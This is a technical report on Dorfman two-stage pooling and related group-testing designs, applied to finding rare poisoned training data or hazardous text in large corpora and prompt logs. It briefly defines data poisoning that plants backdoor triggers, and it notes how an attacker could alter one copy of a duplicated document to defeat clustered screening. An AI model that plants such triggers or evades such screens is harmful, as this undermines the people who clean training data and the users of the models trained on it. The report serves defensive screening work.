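# Dorfman two-stage pooling for finding rare poisoned or dangerous text, and whether clustered duplicates make it cheaper

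## Dorfman's two-stage test and the problem of finding rare dangerous text

Dorfman pooling finds the few members of a large collection that have some property, without testing every member individually. A screener tests the members in groups, clears everything in the groups that test negative, and then tests the members of the positive groups one at a time. Robert Dorfman published the method in 1943 as a cheaper way to screen American recruits for syphilis, and laboratories took it up again during the Covid-19 pandemic. Little published work applies it to text, but the arithmetic does not depend on what is being tested, and some searches through text look much like Dorfman's problem.

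Companies that build language models hold enormous amounts of text, and a little of it may be dangerous. Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data so that the model learns something the planter wants, such as misbehaving whenever a certain phrase appears in a prompt. Hazardous content is text that would help a reader do serious harm, such as working instructions for a weapon, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Prompt logs are an operator's records of what users typed and, usually, what the model answered. A few exchanges may come from people preparing an attack or a crime.

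Suppose a log holds a billion items, a thousand of them are dangerous, and the only reliable test is a long analysis by a large model at one cent an item. Testing everything costs ten million dollars, nearly all of it spent on harmless text. One way to reduce the cost is a cascade, which runs a cheap test on every item and the expensive test only on those the cheap one flags. Another is pooling, which uses one expensive test to cover many items.

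In this report, an item is a single document, training example, prompt or transcript being screened. A positive is an item that is poisoned or dangerous by the screen's definition, and the prevalence, p, is the share of all items that are positive. A pool is a group of items tested together, and the pool size, k, is the number of items in it. A pooled test checks only whether the pool contains at least one positive.

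### The syphilis screen and its arithmetic

In 1943 the US Public Health Service and the Selective Service System, which ran the draft, were trying to weed out every man with syphilis before induction. Each man gave a blood sample, and a laboratory tested it for syphilitic antigen, a good indication of infection. A sample survey would have shown roughly how common syphilis was, but the agencies needed to identify every infected man. Someone cleaning a training corpus likewise needs to find the poisoned documents, not just estimate how many there are.

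In *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, Dorfman (1943) proposed mixing the blood of, say, five men and analysing the mixture. If none of the five carries the antigen, neither does the mixture, so one analysis clears them all. If the mixture tests positive, the laboratory analyses the five samples separately. A single draw of blood from each man is enough for both rounds. The paper is a five-page proposal and does not report that the army adopted the method. In *Dorfman-Rosenblatt Testing*, Landolfi and Lall add David Rosenblatt's name to the method based on an anecdote that Dorfman discussed the problem with him.

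The cost takes three steps to work out. The first stage uses one test for each pool of k items, which comes to 1/k of a test per item. An item then needs a second, individual test only if its pool comes up positive. Any one item is clean with probability 1 − p, so if the items are independent all k are clean with probability (1 − p)^k, and the pool contains at least one positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Adding the two stages gives

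relative cost = 1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k

where relative cost means the expected cost of the procedure divided by the cost of testing every item individually. A value of 0.2 means a fifth of the usual bill, and a value of 1 means no saving at all.

Larger pools need fewer first-stage tests, but each pool is more likely to contain a positive, in which case all its members must be retested. Aldridge and Ellis (2021), in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, show how to choose the pool size k when positives are rare. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to 1 − pk, so the expected number of tests per item is close to 1/k + pk. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives −1/k² + p = 0, hence k = 1/√p. At that size each term equals √p, so the screener runs about as many pooled tests as retests, for a total of about 2√p tests per item.

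Three cases show the scale of the saving.

At a prevalence of 1%, the rule gives a pool size of 10. The exact formula gives 11, which is very slightly better and requires 19.6% as many tests as testing every item individually. Dorfman's table also lists 11, with the percentage rounded to 20%. For a million items with 10,000 positives, that means about 91,000 pooled tests and 105,000 individual ones.

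At a prevalence of 0.1%, the best pool size is 32 items. Testing a million items then takes about 63,000 tests, 6.3% of the number needed to test each item separately.

With a prevalence of one in a million, the best pools hold about 1,000 items, and two-stage testing costs 0.2% as much as testing every item individually. For the billion-item log above, the screener runs a million pooled tests, about a thousand of which are positive, and then tests the million items in those pools individually. At one cent each, these two million tests cost $20,000 instead of $10 million. This assumes that a pooled test of 1,000 items costs only one cent and can detect a single bad item, and both are large assumptions.

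Two-stage pooling takes about 2√p tests per item at prevalence p, so when positives become a hundred times rarer, the number of tests per item falls only tenfold. Dividing by p gives about 2/√p tests for every positive in the collection, which is 20 at a prevalence of 1% and 2,000 at one in a million. Testing individually would take 100 and a million, so pooling saves tests at both prevalences, but it still needs more tests per positive when positives are rarer.

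A screener also has to choose k before knowing p. Within the one programme in Dorfman's figures, prevalence among white men ranged from 0.51% in Wisconsin to 5.05% in Arizona. By the formula, the best pool sizes would have required about 14% as many tests as individual testing in Wisconsin and 43% in Arizona. Someone searching text may be unsure of the prevalence by a factor of a thousand. Suppose a screener expects one positive in a million and uses pools of 1,000, but the true prevalence is 0.1%. The screener would then need 63% as many tests as individual testing, ten times what pools of 32 would have needed. With the opposite mistake, using pools of 32 when the true prevalence is one in a million, the figure is about 3% where 0.2% was possible. This wastes far fewer tests for the same number of texts, which is a reason to lean towards small pools when in doubt. Aldridge and Ellis point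 out that if prevalence is certainly no higher than 1%, pools of ten guarantee that the expected number of tests is below a fifth of the number for individual testing.

### Where pooling stops paying

Pooling loses its advantage when positives are common. With pools of size k and prevalence p, it takes fewer tests on average than testing every text individually only when (1 − p)^k > 1/k, which rearranges to p < 1 − (1/k)^(1/k). This ceiling on prevalence is highest for pools of three, at 30.7%. It is 29.3% for pools of two or four and lower for larger pools, so no pool size helps when prevalence is above about 31%.

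At a prevalence of 30.7%, a pool of three is clean one time in three. The other two times, the screener must also test each item individually. This averages one pooled test and two individual tests per pool, or three tests for three items, the same as without pooling. At 30% prevalence, the best pool size in Dorfman's table requires 99% as many tests as individual testing.

More sophisticated procedures than Dorfman's remain useful at slightly higher prevalence. Malinovsky and Albert (2021), in *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening*, cite Peter Ungar's 1960 proof that no pooling procedure beats individual testing once prevalence passes about 38%. These limits hardly matter in a search for rare text, but they could matter to someone pooling the texts flagged by a good filter that takes little compute, since positives may be common among them.

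### More stages and overlapping pools

Dorfman's procedure sometimes runs a test whose result can already be deduced. If a pool of five is positive and the first four retests are negative, the fifth item must be positive, but the procedure still tests it. Skipping that last test saves very little when pools are large. In 1957 Andrew Sterrett proposed a better fix, in which the members of a positive pool are tested one at a time until the first positive appears. The remaining items are then pooled and the process starts again, since they are probably all negative. Malinovsky and Albert calculate that as prevalence falls towards zero, Dorfman's procedure needs about 1.41 times as many tests as Sterrett's.

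Repeatedly splitting positive pools in half takes far fewer tests than Dorfman's procedure. The screener tests one half of a positive pool, and if that half is negative, the positive must be in the other. Either result halves the number of items left to search. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, describe a version that starts with as many pools as there are positives and repeatedly halves each positive pool. The number of tests is then roughly the number of positives times log₂(items ÷ positives), plus a small multiple of the number of positives. For a thousand positives in a billion items, the main term is 1,000 × log₂(1,000,000), or about 20,000 tests, a hundredth of what Dorfman's procedure needs. However, every pool in the first round holds a million items, and about twenty further rounds must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last.

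Overlapping pools save tests without adding rounds. In the simplest design the screener lays the items out in a square grid and makes one pool from every row and one from every column. A clean item then needs an individual test only if its row and its column both contain some other item that is positive, which is much less likely than one pool containing a positive. With k items in each row and column, Aldridge and Ellis give the relative cost as

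2/k + p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^(k−1))²

The first term counts the tests on the two pools, the second counts the retests of true positives, and the third counts the retests of clean items whose two pools both test positive. For small p, the number of tests shrinks in proportion to p^(2/3), faster than Dorfman's √p. Placing each item in three or more pools improves on this further.

The table compares the procedures, assuming that tests never err. The figures for Sterrett's procedure and the theoretical minimum come from Malinovsky and Albert, and the rest come from Aldridge and Ellis. The minimum comes from information theory. A yes-or-no test yields at most one bit, and identifying the positive items takes at least p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits per item.

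| Procedure | Tests per 100 items, prevalence 1% | Tests per 100 items, prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dorfman | 20 (pools of 11) | 6.3 (pools of 32) |
| Sterrett | 15 (pools of about 15) | 4.6 (pools of about 45) |
| Grid, then individual tests | 14 (pools of 25) | 3.0 (pools of 106) |
| Best overlapping design, then individual tests | 11 (five pools of 63 for each item) | 1.6 (nine pools of 700 for each item) |
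| Minimum for any procedure | 8.1 | 1.1 |

Two stages are enough to get fairly close to the limit if the pools may overlap. *Statistical Physics of Group Testing* (2007) finds that, for small p, the best two-stage designs need about 1.4 times as many tests as the best procedure with unlimited stages. The gains also appear in simulations of finite collections. In *Conservative two-stage group testing in the linear regime*, Aldridge (2020) ran 1,000 simulations of screening about 1,000 items at a prevalence of 2.7%. Dorfman's procedure with pools of seven took 318 tests on average, within one test of the formula's prediction, and a design that placed each item in four overlapping pools of 25 took 245.

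Laboratories still mostly used Dorfman's method. Aldridge and Ellis found that it was the most widely used pooling strategy of the Covid-19 pandemic up to early 2021, mainly for practical reasons. A PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus, takes four to six hours, so many laboratories can fit two rounds into a day but not five. Staff under pressure lose track of samples that pass through many pools. Dorfman's procedure is easy for regulators and the public to understand, and it works tolerably well when prevalence changes. It also confirms every positive with an individual test rather than deducing it from other people's results. The diseases were also not very rare. According to Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, the method is quite effective when prevalence is roughly 2% to 25%, a range in which more complex designs offer less improvement.

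Few of these reasons carry over to text. Software can easily keep track of pools, and an automated test may take seconds. Aldridge and Ellis think that more than two stages may be well worth considering where a very accurate and rapid test exists. There is also more to gain at one positive in a million, where Dorfman's procedure needs about a hundred times as many tests as repeated halving. But every improvement in the table uses larger pools, and a design with pools of 700 depends on a test that can find one bad item among 700.

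### What the formula assumes

Dorfman's formula assumes that the items are independent, that the pooled test makes no errors, and that it uses the same resources as an individual test. There is some reason to doubt each assumption when the items are text.

Independence means that finding one positive item doesn't change the probability that the next is positive. Text collections are full of near-duplicates, and if one member of a cluster of near-duplicates is dangerous, the others probably are too. Random pooling scatters the cluster over many pools, while clustered pooling puts its members in the same pool, so that several positives lead to one round of retests instead of several. Aldridge and Ellis note that this kind of failure of independence helps the screener, because at the same overall prevalence, positives that share pools can only reduce the number of tests.

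Dorfman ignored two kinds of test error, missed positives and false alarms. A test's sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of positives it finds, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean items or pools it flags. Dorfman had some reason to ignore errors, since a footnote explains that syphilis tests detected the antigen even at great dilution. Dilution in the broader sense is the loss of sensitivity when a positive is tested together with many negatives. For PCR tests, Aldridge and Ellis consider it fairly realistic to ignore dilution in pools of ten or fewer, and less so in pools of 100 or more. The one-in-a-million case needs pools of 1,000, and a model reading 1,000 documents may miss the single paragraph that matters.

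The formula assumes that a pooled test costs the same as an individual one. This is nearly true for blood, where one analysis costs about the same whether the tube holds one man's serum or five men's. Dorfman listed as a condition that observing a group must be easier or cheaper than observing its members separately. But a reader, human or machine, who has to go through all k documents in a pool does about k times the work. If a pooled test costs as much as c individual tests, the first term of the formula becomes c/k, and when c reaches k the first stage alone costs as much as testing every document individually. At a prevalence of 1% with pools of 11, the relative cost rises from 20% to 56% if a pooled test costs as much as five individual tests, and to 101% if it costs as much as ten.

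## Theory with perfect tests: how correlation changes the number of tests

Dorfman's formula uses independence only to work out how often a pool is clean. Without that assumption it becomes

relative cost = 1/k + 1 − P(all k items in the pool are negative)

For independent items, the probability that a pool of k contains no positives is (1 − p)^k, where p is the prevalence. Correlation saves tests only if it raises this probability by putting the same number of positives into fewer pools. At a prevalence of 1%, independent items leave 90.4% of pools of ten clean. If positives always came in tens and each ten shared a pool, 99% of pools would be clean, and the expected number of tests would fall from 19.6% to 11% of the number needed to test every item individually.

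### Related people in a queue

In *Group Testing for Case Identification with Correlated Responses*, Lendle, Hudgens and Qaqish (2012) worked out the expected number of tests for several pooling procedures when members of a pool are correlated. They found that putting correlated members in the same pool generally lowers the number, sometimes substantially, compared with arrangements that ignore the correlation.

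Lin, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Positively Correlated Samples Save Pooled Testing Costs*, proved a result of this kind for a queue at a Covid-19 testing site. People arrive in parties, such as families, and the laboratory pools k consecutive people. The model assumes that party sizes are independent draws from one distribution. Each party also has an independently drawn type, and each type has its own prevalence. Within a party, people are infected independently at the prevalence of the party's type. Infections within a party are therefore correlated only because prevalence differs between types. One infected member is evidence that the party belongs to a high-prevalence type, which makes the others more likely to be infected.

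Their first theorem states that pooling consecutive people never takes more tests on average than pooling people at random. If a pool lies inside a single party whose type has prevalence r, it is clean with probability (1 − r)^k, and the overall probability is the average of this over the types. Because x^k is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at least the k-th power of the average of 1 − r, which is (1 − p)^k. A pool that covers parts of several parties splits into independent pieces, and the same inequality applies to each piece.

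The gain depends on how unevenly the positives are spread across groups. Suppose overall prevalence is 1% and each pool of ten texts comes from a single group. If half the groups have a prevalence of 2% and the rest have none, 90.9% of pools are clean, barely more than the 90.4% under independence. If a tenth of the groups have a prevalence of 10% and the rest have none, 93.5% of pools are clean. The share reaches 99% only when every text in one group out of a hundred is positive and all the other groups are clean. Pooling by a loose grouping, such as texts on the same subject, may therefore save very little even if some subjects are several times as dangerous as others.

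The second theorem is that the expected number of tests falls as ω rises, where ω is the probability that the next person in the queue belongs to the same party as the last. Parties average 1/(1 − ω) people, so a higher ω means longer parties. Lin and colleagues prove this by building two queues side by side, one with long parties and one with short, so that each long party covers several whole short ones. The short parties draw their types separately, while the long party draws once for all its members. A single draw makes the whole stretch more likely to be clean, by an extension of the same inequality.

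They also give the probability exactly:

P(all k negative) = π R (T R)^(k−1) 1

Here π is a row listing how common each type is, R is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities that a member of each type is negative, T is a matrix of the probabilities that a member of one type is followed by a member of any given type, and 1 is a column of ones. For each member of the pool in turn, the formula multiplies by the probability of a negative and then by the probability of each possible next type.

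It becomes much simpler when parties are either entirely positive or entirely negative. The first person is negative with probability 1 − p. Each later person is negative for certain if the party continues, and with probability 1 − p if a new one begins. This gives

relative cost = 1/k + 1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − ω)p)^(k−1)

Lin and colleagues prove that this case needs the fewest tests possible in their model for a given p and ω. It is also the closest to near-duplicate text, where copies of a dangerous document are normally dangerous and copies of a harmless one are normally harmless. The table gives their results for the best pool size at each setting.

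| Prevalence | Independent people | Parties of 2 on average | Parties of 10 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.6% (pools of 11) | 14.4% (pools of 15) | 7.1% (pools of 32) |
| 5% | 42.6% (pools of 5) | 32.7% (pools of 7) | 18.1% (pools of 15) |
| 10% | 59.4% (pools of 4) | 46.7% (pools of 5) | 27.7% (pools of 11) |

Much of the gain comes from the larger pools. At 1% prevalence with parties of ten, a laboratory using Dorfman's pools of 11 would need 11.1% as many tests as individual testing, compared with 7.1% for pools of 32. But a screener must know the typical length of a party to choose the larger size, and Lin and colleagues regard ω as generally unknown and difficult to estimate.

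They also compare Dorfman's procedure with designs that put each sample in several overlapping pools. At 1% prevalence, the best of those designs needs 12.2% as many tests as individual testing, and Dorfman's procedure with the best pool size needs fewer only once parties average about three people. At 10% prevalence, even slight correlation is enough for Dorfman's procedure to need fewer. The comparison favors Dorfman's procedure because the figures for overlapping pools don't account for correlation, and because prevalence in text screening will mostly be far below 1%.

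### From a queue to a network

A queue puts related people next to each other, which a collection of text may not do. Lin and colleagues extend the idea to a social network that links people in frequent contact. Their algorithm starts with each person in a separate set and repeatedly merges the two sets with the strongest association, which it calculates from direct links and shared contacts. The final merge leaves everyone in a single line, which the laboratory cuts into pools. A text screener could do much the same with a network that links similar documents.

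They tested the algorithm on simulated outbreaks in four networks of about 1,000 to 2,900 members. Three networks came from real data (email, political blogs and Facebook) and one was artificial. In each run, one to five random people started infected, each infected person passed the disease to each contact with probability 0.1, and the spread stopped after two steps. Average prevalence ranged from about 1% to 12%. Averaged over 10,000 runs with pools of ten, the algorithm used roughly 20% to 35% fewer tests than random pooling on the real networks and 10% to 13% fewer on the artificial one.

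The researchers built the artificial network from a ring of neighbours by rewiring half of its links at random. It therefore had much less local clustering than the real networks, which gave the algorithm fewer tight groups to find. All of these savings are measured against random pooling at the same pool size, so they leave out whatever larger pools might have added. They also come from a disease that infects only some of a person's contacts. Copies of one poisoned document should be more strongly correlated than those contacts are.

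### Why correlation tends to favour larger pools

*Optimal Dorfman Group Testing for Symmetric Distributions* (Landolfi and Lall, 2023) studies exchangeable items, meaning that relabelling them does not change any probability. Exchangeable items can still be correlated. Samples from one nursing home are an example, if the laboratory knows that the residents' infections are related but has no reason to treat one pair of residents differently from another.

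In such a batch, the chance that a pool is clean depends only on its size. Landolfi and Lall write q(h) for the probability that a pool of h items is all negative, and prove that this function determines the entire joint distribution. A pool of two or more items then takes 1 + h(1 − q(h)) tests on average. The best pool sizes add up to the batch size and give the smallest expected number of tests in total. An algorithm can find them by solving a batch of one item, then two, then three, using the earlier answers each time. Its running time grows with the square of the batch size, while the number of ways to divide a batch into pools grows much faster. Applied to records from a Covid-19 laboratory, the method found a more efficient set of pools than the laboratory had used.

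The function also explains the larger pools in the table above. When items are independent, each additional item multiplies q by the same factor, 1 − p. When they are correlated because batches differ in prevalence, and the items already in the pool are all clean, the batch is probably safe, so the next item is less likely than average to be positive. Suppose again that a tenth of batches have a prevalence of 10% and the rest have none. The first item in a pool has a 1% chance of being positive. If the first nine are clean, the tenth has a 0.4% chance, and if the first twenty are clean, the next has about a 0.1% chance.

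In this example, enlarging the pool keeps reducing the expected number of tests until the pool holds the whole batch. Pools of 11 need 16.0% as many tests as testing each item separately, and a single pool for a batch of 80 needs 11.2%. In the extreme case, a batch is either entirely positive or entirely negative. Landolfi and Lall give each an even chance to show how dependent exchangeable items can be. Then q(h) is one half at every size, so a larger pool is no more likely to be positive and spreads the first test over more items. *Group Testing in a Pandemic* (Augenblick, Kolstad and colleagues, 2020) likewise finds that the best group size and the efficiency of testing both increase with the correlation of risk inside a group.

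However, larger pools make the number of tests less predictable. *Group Testing under Superspreading Dynamics* (Tsirtsis, De and colleagues, 2021) simulates the contacts of a person with Covid-19, assuming that most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. The simulated patients infect 2.5 contacts on average, but about 72% infect nobody, compared with about 8% if infections were independent with the same average. The paper's method takes this uneven spread into account when choosing pool sizes. For patients with 20 contacts, it most often took about 50% fewer tests than pools sized on the assumption of independence, but occasionally it took twice as many. This variation is a real risk for a clinic tracing one patient, but a screen with thousands of pools would average most of it out.

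### Whole clusters in the same pool

The simplest model of duplicated text gives a formula that is easy to use. It is a short derivation from Dorfman's. Suppose a corpus consists of clusters of m identical items, each cluster is positive with probability p independently of the others, and the screener never splits a cluster between pools. A pool of k items then contains k/m clusters and is clean if all of them are, so

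relative cost = 1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^(k/m)

When positives are rare, (1 − p)^(k/m) is close to 1 − pk/m, so the number of tests per item is about 1/k + pk/m. This is the approximation for independent items with p replaced by p/m. The best pool size is therefore about √(m/p), which takes about 2√(p/m) tests per item. Clustered pooling thus divides the number of tests by about √m and multiplies the best pool size by about √m.

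At a prevalence of 0.1% with clusters of ten, the best pools hold 100 items. A million items then need 10,000 pooled tests, about 100 of which are positive, and about 10,000 retests. The total is 2.0% of the tests needed to check every item individually, compared with 6.3% when items are independent. With clusters of a hundred and pools of 300, it falls to about 0.6%. These pool sizes assume that the test still works on such large pools. In *Correlation Improves Group Testing*, Wan, Zhang and Frazier (2021) argue that ignoring dilution leads to inaccurate conclusions about correlation.

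The pools don't have to line up exactly with the clusters. In the model of the queue, a pool of k people includes members of 1 + (k − 1)/m parties on average, where m is the average party size, because parties often straddle the boundary between two pools. If pools contained only whole parties of equal size, each would have k/m parties. The difference is less than one party per pool, so when positives are rare it adds fewer than p tests per person, where p is the prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence with clusters averaging ten, the number of tests rises only from 2.0% to 2.1% of the number needed for individual testing. Sorting a corpus so that similar items are adjacent and then cutting it into equal pools would therefore save nearly as many tests as pooling whole clusters.

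Duplicates in the harmless text also make little difference. Only pools that contain positives need retests, so the number of retests depends on how many clusters the positives form. If a million items contain 1,000 positives in 100 clusters of ten, and no cluster is split between pools, at most 100 pools are positive, even if every harmless document is unique. The formula above therefore still holds approximately, with m as the average number of positives per cluster.

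This measure of m gives a lot of weight to positives that have no copies. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 positives form 50 clusters of ten and the other 500 are unique. Counting each unique item as a cluster, there are 550 clusters, and m is only 1.8. At the best pool size, pooling then takes about 4.7% as many tests as testing every item individually. That is a quarter fewer tests than pooling needs when items are independent, compared with two thirds fewer if all the positives were in clusters of ten. A corpus may therefore contain some large clusters of dangerous text and still offer only a modest gain, because isolated items account for most of the positive pools.

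### What random pooling loses

Clusters do almost nothing for a screener who fills pools at random from a large corpus. In a corpus of N items in clusters of m, two randomly chosen items belong to the same cluster with probability (m − 1)/(N − 1). A pool contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs from the same cluster is

k(k − 1)/2 × (m − 1)/(N − 1)

With a million items, clusters of ten and pools of 32, this comes to 496 × 9/999,999, or about 0.0045. Fewer than one pool in 200 contains two copies of the same text, and the copies save retests only if they are dangerous. Multiplying by the prevalence of 0.1% gives an upper bound on the saving of about 0.0000045 tests per item, or four or five tests out of 63,000 over the whole corpus. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, random pooling likewise needed almost the same number of tests as Dorfman's formula predicts for independent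 people.

*Hierarchical Pooling Strategy Optimization for Accelerating Asymptomatic COVID-19 Screening* recommends randomising samples so that people from the same family, company or school are not tested together. This makes a formula that assumes independence more accurate, but removes the correlation that could have saved tests. Shuffling documents before pooling would have the same effect on a text screen.

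### The most that clustering can save

However strongly the positives cluster, every one of them sits in a positive pool, so the screener must retest at least a share p of all items. The relative cost at a given pool size therefore cannot fall below

1/k + p

The identity gives the same limit, since a pool cannot be all negative more often than any one of its members is negative.

At the best pool size for independent items, 1/√p, screening takes about 2√p tests per item if the items are independent and at least √p + p if they are clustered. Clustering can therefore save at most about half of the tests if the screener keeps that pool size. At 0.1% prevalence with pools of 32, perfect clustering would lower the number of tests from 6.3 to 3.2 per 100 items. Once clusters are large enough to fill whole pools, larger ones save no more tests.

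The screener must use larger pools to save more than half. With pools of 100, the minimum is 1.1% of the tests needed to check each text individually, and clusters of ten already bring the number down to 2.0%. Most of the gain from clustering disappears if large pools are impractical, either because the test misses too much or because a model has to read every word.

### When positive correlation raises the number of tests

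It is tempting to conclude that positive correlation always helps, but correlation between pairs is not enough. Take three items with these probabilities:

- all three negative: 0.10
- exactly one positive: 0.16 for each of the three possibilities
- exactly two positive: 0.08 for each of the three possibilities
- all three positive: 0.18

Each item is positive with probability 0.16 + 2 × 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.50. Both items in any pair are positive with probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, more than the 0.25 expected under independence, so every pair is positively correlated. But all three items are negative with probability 0.10, compared with 0.125 under independence. Pooling these three therefore takes more tests on average than pooling three independent items with the same prevalence.

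The same thing can happen when positives are rare, not only at a prevalence of 50%, where nobody would pool items. Suppose each of three items is positive with probability 1%, exactly two are never positive, and all three are positive with probability 0.012%. Each pair is then positive together with probability 0.012%, above the 0.010% for independent items. The pool is clean with probability 97.024%, compared with 97.030% for independent items, so the positive correlation makes a clean pool slightly less likely.

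Pairwise correlation depends on how many pairs of positives share a pool, while the number of retests depends on how many pools are positive. When s positives fall in one pool instead of s separate pools, they form s(s − 1)/2 pairs and reduce the number of positive pools by s − 1. For example, two positives form one pair and remove one positive pool, while three form three pairs but remove only two. A given number of pairs therefore reduces the number of retests least when the positives are concentrated in a few pools.

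Lin and colleagues point to a stronger condition, called association, that does guarantee the result. It requires a covariance of zero or more between any two quantities that never decrease as more items become positive. The three items in the first example do not meet this condition. If two of them are negative, the third is negative with probability 0.10/0.26, or 38%, compared with 50% without that information. This cannot happen in the model of the queue, because clean neighbours are always evidence of a safer party.

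Near-duplicate text should usually fit the queue model, since copies tend to share a label. An attacker could break this pattern by altering one copy of a harmless document that appears many times. The poisoned copy's nearest neighbours would then all be clean, so pooling it with them would save no tests. When positives are rare, it would also add almost no tests, since each poisoned item would make about one pool test positive whether or not it was pooled with its neighbours.

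### The case for mixing clusters

Most of this literature recommends pooling related items. *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections* (2026), for example, cites earlier work that treats two-stage testing as a network-partitioning problem and reduces the expected number of tests by grouping correlated infections into relatively small pools. The strongest contrary result is in *Distributionally Robust Group Testing with Correlation Information* (*Management Science*). It finds that when clusters are independent of each other but correlated internally, pools drawn from different clusters are effective, particularly when prevalence and correlation are low. A 2024 summary of the work from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences adds that high prevalence or high correlation tends to favour individual testing or pools from a single cluster.

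The disagreement comes largely from how much each approach assumes the screener knows. In the queue model, the types and the lengths of the parties determine the whole joint distribution. The robust method uses only the prevalence and the correlation of each pair. Many joint distributions fit those numbers, and the method guards against the worst of them. It also minimises a weighted sum of tests and wrong results, so its recommendations do not depend on the number of tests alone.

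A simplified version, counting only tests and assuming that they never err, shows how this caution can favour mixing. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members of a cluster. They are both positive with probability t = p² + ρp(1 − p). By the argument about pairs, the worst distribution for a pool from one cluster is the one in which the pool contains no positives, exactly one, or k. All the coinciding pairs then come from pools that are entirely positive, which happens with probability t. Exactly one item is positive with probability k(p − t), so the pool is positive with probability

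k(p − t) + t = kp − (k − 1)t

If a pool contains one item from each of k clusters, its members are independent, so it is positive with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At 1% prevalence with pools of ten, a mixed pool is positive 9.56% of the time. If the correlation inside clusters is 2%, a pool from a single cluster is positive up to 9.73% of the time, so in that worst case the mixed pool needs slightly fewer tests. The worst-case rate equals the mixed pool's rate at a correlation of about 4%, or about 1.5% with 0.1% prevalence and pools of 32. If the correlation is 90%, as it might be among close copies, a single-cluster pool of ten at 1% prevalence is positive at most 1.9% of the time.

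In this simplified analysis, the dissent matters for loosely related texts but hardly at all for near-duplicates. Even for loosely related texts the difference is small, under 0.2 percentage points in the example. Caution about the joint distribution makes more sense against an attacker, who can choose where to plant text, than against a virus. In a case study using Covid-19 data from Hong Kong, the robust method saved up to 0.1 tests per person compared with pooling that assumed independence, and up to 0.5 compared with the rule of thumb in use there. The first comparison is more relevant because it isolates the value of knowing about correlation.

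### Bursts of positives when there is only one round

Clustering also helps when a screener must choose every pool before seeing any results. Ravi and Shomorony (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Markovian Correlation*, study a line of items in which each item's chance of being positive depends on the item before it, so positives come in bursts. Their design picks random blocks of neighbouring items, then tests a random selection from those blocks. The decoding step clears every item that appeared in a negative test, then marks a remaining item as positive if it appeared in more than a set number of tests.

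When positives are extremely rare, the error rate of Ravi and Shomorony's design tends to zero as the collection grows, and the design uses at most about 1.44 times the theoretical minimum number of tests. They note that this matches what is possible for independent items, and show that the number of tests falls as the expected burst length rises. When positives are less rare, the design beats the best scheme that ignores correlation only for some parameters.

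The theoretical minimum shows how much of the benefit Dorfman's procedure leaves unused. For independent items at a prevalence of 0.1%, identifying every positive takes at least 1.1 tests per 100 items. If the positives come in bursts averaging ten, the same calculation needs the information, in bits per item, in a chain that switches between the two states. Writing H(x) for −x log₂x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), this is

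p H(1/10) + (1 − p) H(a)

where a, about 0.0001, is the chance that a burst begins after a negative item. The two terms come to about 0.0005 and 0.0015 bits, so the minimum falls to 0.19 tests per 100 items, nearly a sixth of what it was. Dorfman's procedure improves only about threefold, from 6.3 tests per 100 items to 2.1. It uses about five times the minimum when positives are scattered and about eleven times when they come in bursts.

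## Theory with imperfect tests: missed items and false alarms

A pooled test can miss positives, and it can flag pools that contain none. Clustering reduces misses, because copies of a dangerous text are easier to detect when they share a pool. It helps much less with false alarms. If a test often flags clean pools, most retests go to harmless items, so grouping the positives barely reduces the number of tests.

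### How dilution works

Mixing one positive sample with nine clean ones cuts the concentration of virus to a tenth. In the usual model, each sample has a load v, which is zero if the sample is clean, and a test at load v comes up positive with probability g(v). This probability rises with v, and g(0) = 0, so clean samples never cause false alarms. A pool tests positive with probability g(V̄), where V̄ is the average load of its members. If every positive has a load of 1, a pool of ten has an average load of 0.1 with one positive and 0.3 with three.

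Morjaria, Bulusu and colleagues, in *Density-Dependent Group Testing*, study a version in which the probability of a positive result depends only on the share of the pool that is positive. *An Accurate Model for SARS-CoV-2 Pooled RT-PCR Test Errors* (2021) reports that most analyses of pooling errors make a simpler assumption, that extra positives in a pool do not make a positive result more likely. Under that assumption, clustering can save tests but cannot improve sensitivity.

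For text, the load might be the length or explicitness of the dangerous passage. The formula is only an analogy, because a language model does not average its input. The results below apply to text to the extent that a model is more likely to detect a dangerous passage when that passage makes up more of the pool.

### Copies in the same pool are easier to find

The main theorem of *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (Wan, Zhang and Frazier, *Management Science*, 2025) compares random and clustered pooling at the same prevalence and pool size. As prevalence approaches zero, clustered pooling is at least as sensitive as random pooling, and it is strictly more sensitive if g is strictly increasing.

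The proof starts from the fact that Dorfman's procedure finds a positive only if two tests succeed, one on the pool and one on the item. Writing V for the item's own load,

sensitivity = average of g(V̄) × g(V) over all positives

When positives are very rare, random pooling almost never puts two in the same pool, so V̄ is V/k. Under clustered pooling, some positives share a pool however low the prevalence is. The average load in those pools is above V/k, and since g is increasing, the pooled test is at least as likely to detect these positives as it would be under random pooling. The second factor, g(V), is the same under both kinds of pooling.

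The theorem requires clusters that persist as positives become rarer. Wan, Zhang and Frazier assume that each close contact of an infected person is infected with at least some fixed probability, and that contacts share a pool with at least some fixed probability. Near-duplicates of a dangerous document should meet both conditions if the screener can recognise them as near-duplicates. Pooling near-duplicates together doesn't help detect a dangerous document with no copies, because its load is as diluted as before.

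In their simulation of 12,000 people in households, with 1% prevalence and pools of six, clustering raised sensitivity from 81.9% to 86.0%, compared with 95% for individual testing. It also slightly reduced the number of tests, from 21.4% to 20.7% of what individual testing would need. The gain is modest partly because an infected person passed the virus to each other household member only 16.6% of the time. Copies of a poisoned document would be much more strongly correlated.

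Some of the gain in disease testing may not carry over to text, however. Viral loads vary enormously, so a person with a high load can make the pool test positive and lead to the detection of an infected relative whose own sample was too weak to trigger the test. Copies of one text all have equally weak signals, and pooling them together helps only because those signals add up. A pool of k containing m copies therefore has the same concentration as a pool of k/m containing one.

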